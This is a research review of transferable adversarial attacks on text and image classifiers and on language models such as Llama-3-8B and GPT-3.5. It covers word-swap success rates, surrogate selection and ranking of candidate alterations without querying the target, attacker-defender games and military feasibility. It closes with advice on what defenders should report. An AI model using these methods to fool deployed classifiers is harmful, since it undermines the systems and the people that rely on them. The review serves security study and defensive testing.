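In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger word swaps on both small classifiers and large language models. They used four surrogates at a time and never included the target, but when the target was BERT, two of the surrogates were RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are variants of BERT's architecture. Their method first changes more words than the limit allows, then undoes the changes that matter least. The limit was 0.15, apparently meaning 15% of the words. The table gives success rates on AG News and on Yelp reviews of businesses.

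| Target | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| LSTM | 63.2% | 93.6% |
| TextCNN, a convolutional network | 63.7% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

These rates overstate how often an attacker with a single attempt would succeed. Liu and colleagues allowed ten versions of each text against the small classifiers, and presumably against the language models too, and counted a success if any version worked. On AG News, an attacker who sent BERT one version at random would succeed between 5.9% of the time, if only one in ten worked for each text it misclassified, and 58.8%, if all ten did.

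Text length probably explains some of the difference between the datasets. A 15% limit allows more swaps in a long review than in a short news item, and their effects can add up. Among sentiment tasks, success against BERT rose from 70.2% on the short MR texts to 93.0% on Yelp and 99.1% on long IMDB reviews. Adversarial training reduced success against BERT to 33.3% on AG News but only to 85.4% on IMDB. Short news summaries may therefore be harder to attack than full articles.

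The language models labelled only 75% to 82% of unaltered AG News items correctly, compared with about 90% or more for the small classifiers. This suggests that Liu and colleagues prompted the language models instead of training them on the dataset. If so, the attacks transferred to models that had no special training on the surrogates' labelled articles. But AG News has been public for years, and the dataset or its source articles may have been in the language models' pretraining data. All three language models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

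Language models often make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. Models from one developer probably share a lot of training text, but they also share training methods.

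*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) finds similar overlap in models' errors when they classify political texts, a task closer to event coding. It measures overlap as the number of texts both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. If two models each misread 100 of 1,000 texts and have 50 errors in common, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. Independent errors would give about 10/190, or 5%. The researchers found overlaps far above what independent errors would produce. They suggest that similar training data and procedures are the likely cause, but didn't test this.

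Some texts may just be hard to classify. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) proposes a similar explanation for failures shared by commercial systems. None of these studies varies how much web text two language models have in common, so they can't separate the effect of hard texts from that of shared training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) did vary whether smaller models shared training data, and found that sharing it often made them fail the same people. Sharing a pretrained model, and therefore the data it was trained on, didn't always have that effect.

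## Estimating success without seeing the target's answers

Szegedy and colleagues showed that some adversarial examples transfer, and most later experiments measured what share of them do. But an attacker with one attempt and no feedback needs to know whether a particular altered photograph or article will fool a particular target. Even if they know that an attack has a 40% success rate, they can't tell from that whether their own input will succeed.

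How much this matters depends on the cost of failure. An attempt with probability *p* of success is worth making if

*p* > cost of failure / (cost of failure + gain from success)

If failure would harm the attacker nine times as much as success would help, an attempt is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 90%. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) gives the example of someone trying to pass an airport's face recognition system undetected, who would not accept even a 20% risk of failure. If the harm is only a tenth of the benefit, *p* need only exceed about 9%. For example, a newspaper that swaps a few synonyms may lose almost nothing if the classifier still labels the article correctly.

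### Same data and design, different random starts

Katzir and Elovici trained 102 copies of the VGG-19 network on the same CIFAR-10 images. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. Two served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. The researchers used each surrogate to make 100 altered versions of each of 100 photographs, with identical attack settings. They then checked whether each altered version from one surrogate had the same result on a given target as its counterpart from the other.

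The results matched 80% of the time for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones, so about a fifth of outcomes depended on which surrogate the attacker trained. In many of the matches, neither alteration fooled any target. Without those cases, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones. For untargeted attacks, these figures imply that neither alteration fooled any target in about 726 of every 1,000 comparisons. In the other 274, the surrogates agreed about 74 times and disagreed about 200 times.

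Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting whether a single adversarial example will transfer is "practically impossible" without the target's weights. They attribute this to the decision boundary, where a model switches from one label to another. Training examples largely determine the boundary near them, but where examples are sparse, its position depends partly on the random starting weights. So even an attacker with the exact training set and the right architecture would not know exactly where the target's boundary lies.

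The attack in this experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because it produces alterations that barely cross the surrogate's boundary. Suppose a surrogate switches from "airfield" to "port" when some measurement falls below 0.50, while two targets switch at 0.48 and 0.45. Lowering the measurement from 0.60 to 0.49 fools only the surrogate, while lowering it to 0.40 fools all three. In an earlier experiment with the same design and dataset, Katzir and Elovici's alterations transferred 36% of the time on average, whereas Bose and colleagues' generator reached 87% between networks trained on different CIFAR-10 images.

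The most obvious way for an attacker to predict success is to take an image altered using one surrogate and try it on several others. The agreement figures also don't show how well this works, because each surrogate produced its own alteration, so the researchers were comparing two different altered images.

Other results from Katzir and Elovici suggest that this would help. They made 100 alterations of each of 1,000 handwritten digits and measured how many of 100 networks each alteration fooled. On average, an alteration fooled 8% of the networks. The standard deviation was 18 percentage points across all alterations but averaged only 2 points among alterations of the same digit, so some digits were consistently easier to attack than others.

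On CIFAR-10, the overall standard deviation was 45 points. If that figure refers to the untargeted attacks, which averaged 36%, it is close to 48 points, the largest value possible with that average. Most alterations must then have fooled either nearly all the targets or nearly none, and a test on a few spare networks would usually have shown which. The paper describes perfect transfer as extremely rare, but an alteration that fools 95 of 100 targets is still reliable enough for many attackers.

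Spare surrogates are less useful if the target is a different kind of model. Katzir and Elovici tried their altered digits on 100 random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees. The forests misclassified 74% of them, compared with 8% for the neural networks. An alteration's success on one kind of model had a correlation of only 0.24 with its success on the other, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

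### Ten surrogates and one attempt

Suppose an attacker makes ten versions of every image, one with each of ten surrogates, and each surrogate's versions fool the target on 20% of images. For what share of images does at least one of the ten versions fool the target?

If the surrogates succeed independently, all ten fail on 0.8^10, or about 11%, of images, so at least one succeeds on about 89%. If they all succeed on the same images, at least one succeeds on only 20%. The next table shows both cases for 1,000 images.

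| | Independent | Perfectly dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Images with at least one successful version | about 893 | 200 |
| Successful versions out of 10,000 | about 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected successes with one randomly chosen version per image | 200 | 200 |

An attacker who can submit only one version succeeds 20% of the time in both cases, unless they have a way to tell which surrogate to trust. The 89% success rate assumes an attacker who can try all ten versions. The best-surrogate results for deepfake detectors likewise assume an attacker who can try several versions.

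Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) found in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* that transferred attacks can do far worse than attacks that query the target if the attacker picks the surrogate at random. Their method for choosing a good surrogate requires a few queries to the target, so an attacker with no access can't use it.

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, propose a method that needs no queries. Elovici is also one of this paper's authors. They accept that certainty is impossible, but argue that an attacker can estimate which alteration has the best chance. One surrogate produces the alterations, and others test them:

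score = number of other surrogates fooled / number of other surrogates tested

An alteration that fools eight of ten other surrogates scores 0.8, and the attacker submits the alteration with the highest score. Levy and colleagues report that their ranking strategy raised the success rate from about 20%, roughly that of random selection, to nearly what an attacker could achieve by testing every candidate on the target itself. In some scenarios it reached 100%.

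Ranking possible attacks by their estimated chance of success is a good answer to the claim that nothing useful can be predicted, but how much it helps depends on what the attacker can choose. Someone writing malware may be able to pick the most promising of many programs, while someone hiding a particular airfield can choose only among alterations to it. In the perfectly dependent example, ranking the ten versions of one image would not help, because they all succeed or all fail, but ranking the images could be very useful because it might identify the 200 vulnerable ones.

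The score estimates success against models like the attacker's surrogates. If all the surrogates started from ImageNet weights and the target didn't, an alteration could fool every surrogate by exploiting a weakness the target lacks. This can happen even if the attacker collected the right public data. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transferred attacks still have no guarantee of success.

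### What it is worth to know the target's defences

An attacker might improve the odds of success by learning something about how the developers trained the target. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum calculate how much an attacker gains from knowing whether the target is "defended", for instance by adversarial training. They ran nine attacks, using 181 models in all, on classifiers for CIFAR-10 (with a perturbation budget of 8/255) and ImageNet (4/255).

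They then treated the results as a game. The defender chooses a defended or an undefended target, and the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended surrogate. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate on altered images, including mistakes it would have made anyway. These are the payoffs for one of the stronger attacks:

| Dataset | Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|---|
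| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

On ImageNet, if both sides choose in secret, the defender does best by using an undefended model about 21.5% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks. If the defender has to reveal its choice, it does best with a defended model. The attacker then responds with a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%, which is 0.34 percentage points higher than when the choice is secret.

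On CIFAR-10, knowing the defender's choice does not improve this attack. The defended target has a lower error rate against either surrogate, so the attacker can already predict the choice. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, knowing the choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points.

These gains are small because the game assumes that both sides know the whole payoff table and play perfectly. An attacker who guesses wrong loses much more. Against a defended CIFAR-10 target, switching from an undefended to a defended surrogate raises the error rate from 15.68% to 29.47%. These models already misclassify 12.28% of unaltered images, so the switch increases the error added by the attack from 3.40 to 17.19 percentage points, about fivefold.

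The game also assumes that every image the target receives is altered. In practice most images are ordinary, and the undefended CIFAR-10 models misclassify only 5.98% of those. If the attacker always matched the defender's choice, a defended model would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 10% of images were altered. A service that expects few attacks might reasonably choose an undefended model, unless a mistake on an altered image would be especially harmful. An outsider then couldn't deduce the defender's choice from the payoffs, so information about it could be worth much more than one point.

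Fenaux and colleagues also asked whether better-defended models make better surrogates. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they resisted an attack with full access, divided them into ten groups, and used one model from each group to attack the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's resistance and its success on other models was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that resistance matters little. But with only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, or a real relation could go undetected.

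### Whether an attacker would find it practical

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, argue that most attackers would have better options. They considered an enemy trying to hide something valuable from US military sensors. They first measured how much different kinds of knowledge helped an attacker, using a small convolutional network that labelled 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

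| What the attacker knows | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weights, training data and architecture | 65 |
| Training data and architecture | 63 |
| Architecture only | 58 |
| Training data only | 57 |
| None of these | 55 |

Knowing the training data added two points for an attacker with the wrong architecture and five for an attacker with the right one. Zhang and colleagues advise the military to protect its training data, but acknowledge that such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in this test. The report doesn't appear to give the perturbation budget or any measure of variation between training runs, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

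The attacker without the training data may also have had very similar images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that this attacker could still train a close copy of the target. When they blurred the surrogate's training images to imitate data from a different sensor, the attack weakened by only two points. The 55-point drop is therefore weak evidence about an attacker whose images come from an entirely different source.

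In a field test, Zhang and colleagues attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, giving the attacker full knowledge of the three models used to detect it. The printed patterns were less effective than patterns added to image files, which had reduced detection almost to zero. They could prevent a model from locating the Jeep correctly, but they stopped working above about 100 feet, when the camera could no longer resolve them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at realistic distances, which would rule out hiding a moving vehicle.

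They add that video gives the defender many chances. At 30 frames a second, even an attack that succeeds on 99% of frames would let the model identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the attack succeeds or fails independently on each frame. But neighbouring frames look nearly identical, so an alteration that fools a model on one will probably fool it on the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer. A satellite that takes occasional still pictures gives the defender far fewer chances.

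Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that simpler methods often work better. For example, lowering the sampling rate of voice recordings cut a speaker-recognition system's accuracy from 82% to 32%, while an adversarial attack cut it only to 70%. This comparison somewhat overstates the simple method's advantage, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker recognition.

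The study doesn't cover decoys, which an enemy could use to waste analysts' time. It also excludes changes to image files, on the grounds that an attacker would first have to break into the military's network and could then do worse things. This argument is strong for satellite images but not for news text, which a newspaper can change without a break-in.

Later work partly supports the study. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also says that ordinary cyberattacks are often more practical than adversarial examples for attackers who can get into the AI system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first protection against many adversarial attacks, but recommends that the US Air Force also test attacks on the AI component itself.

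### What a defender should report

A defender who tests a model against surrogates trained on public data should report the result for every surrogate, because an average can hide one that works very well. Suppose attacks built on ten surrogates succeed 20% of the time on average against each of two targets. All ten succeed at that rate against the first target, but against the second, nine succeed 12% of the time and the tenth succeeds 92% of the time. An attacker who happened to train the tenth surrogate would nearly always fool the second target. The report should therefore give the lowest, median and highest rates, and describe what the most successful surrogate had in common with the target.

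That description should cover training data, pretrained weights, architecture and defences. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* criticises the common practice of training the surrogate on exactly the target's dataset, which gives the attacker more information than an outsider would have. Testing only undefended surrogates has the opposite effect when the target is defended, as the fivefold difference on CIFAR-10 shows.

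The defender should also train each surrogate several times from different random starts, and draw new training samples if the attacker would have only part of the data. Richards and colleagues found that results varied more between runs when the models shared few classes, so a single run is least reliable in the cases most like a real outsider's situation. Testing more images doesn't reduce this variation. With 1,000 images and a 20% success rate, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, but that reflects only the choice of images, not the choice of surrogate or training run.

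For each image, the report should list how many surrogates produced a successful alteration. This separates a target with a few very vulnerable images from one that any image might fool. Levy and colleagues propose another measure, "transferability at *k*", which is the success rate of the *k* alterations that the attacker would rank highest without seeing the target's answers. With *k* set to 1, it describes an attacker who gets a single attempt. One attempt can only succeed or fail, so the defender should repeat the test many times.

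Unlike the attacker, defenders can test the exact model they will deploy. But if they retrain it, even on the same data, they have to repeat the tests, because the new random initialization may move the decision boundary.
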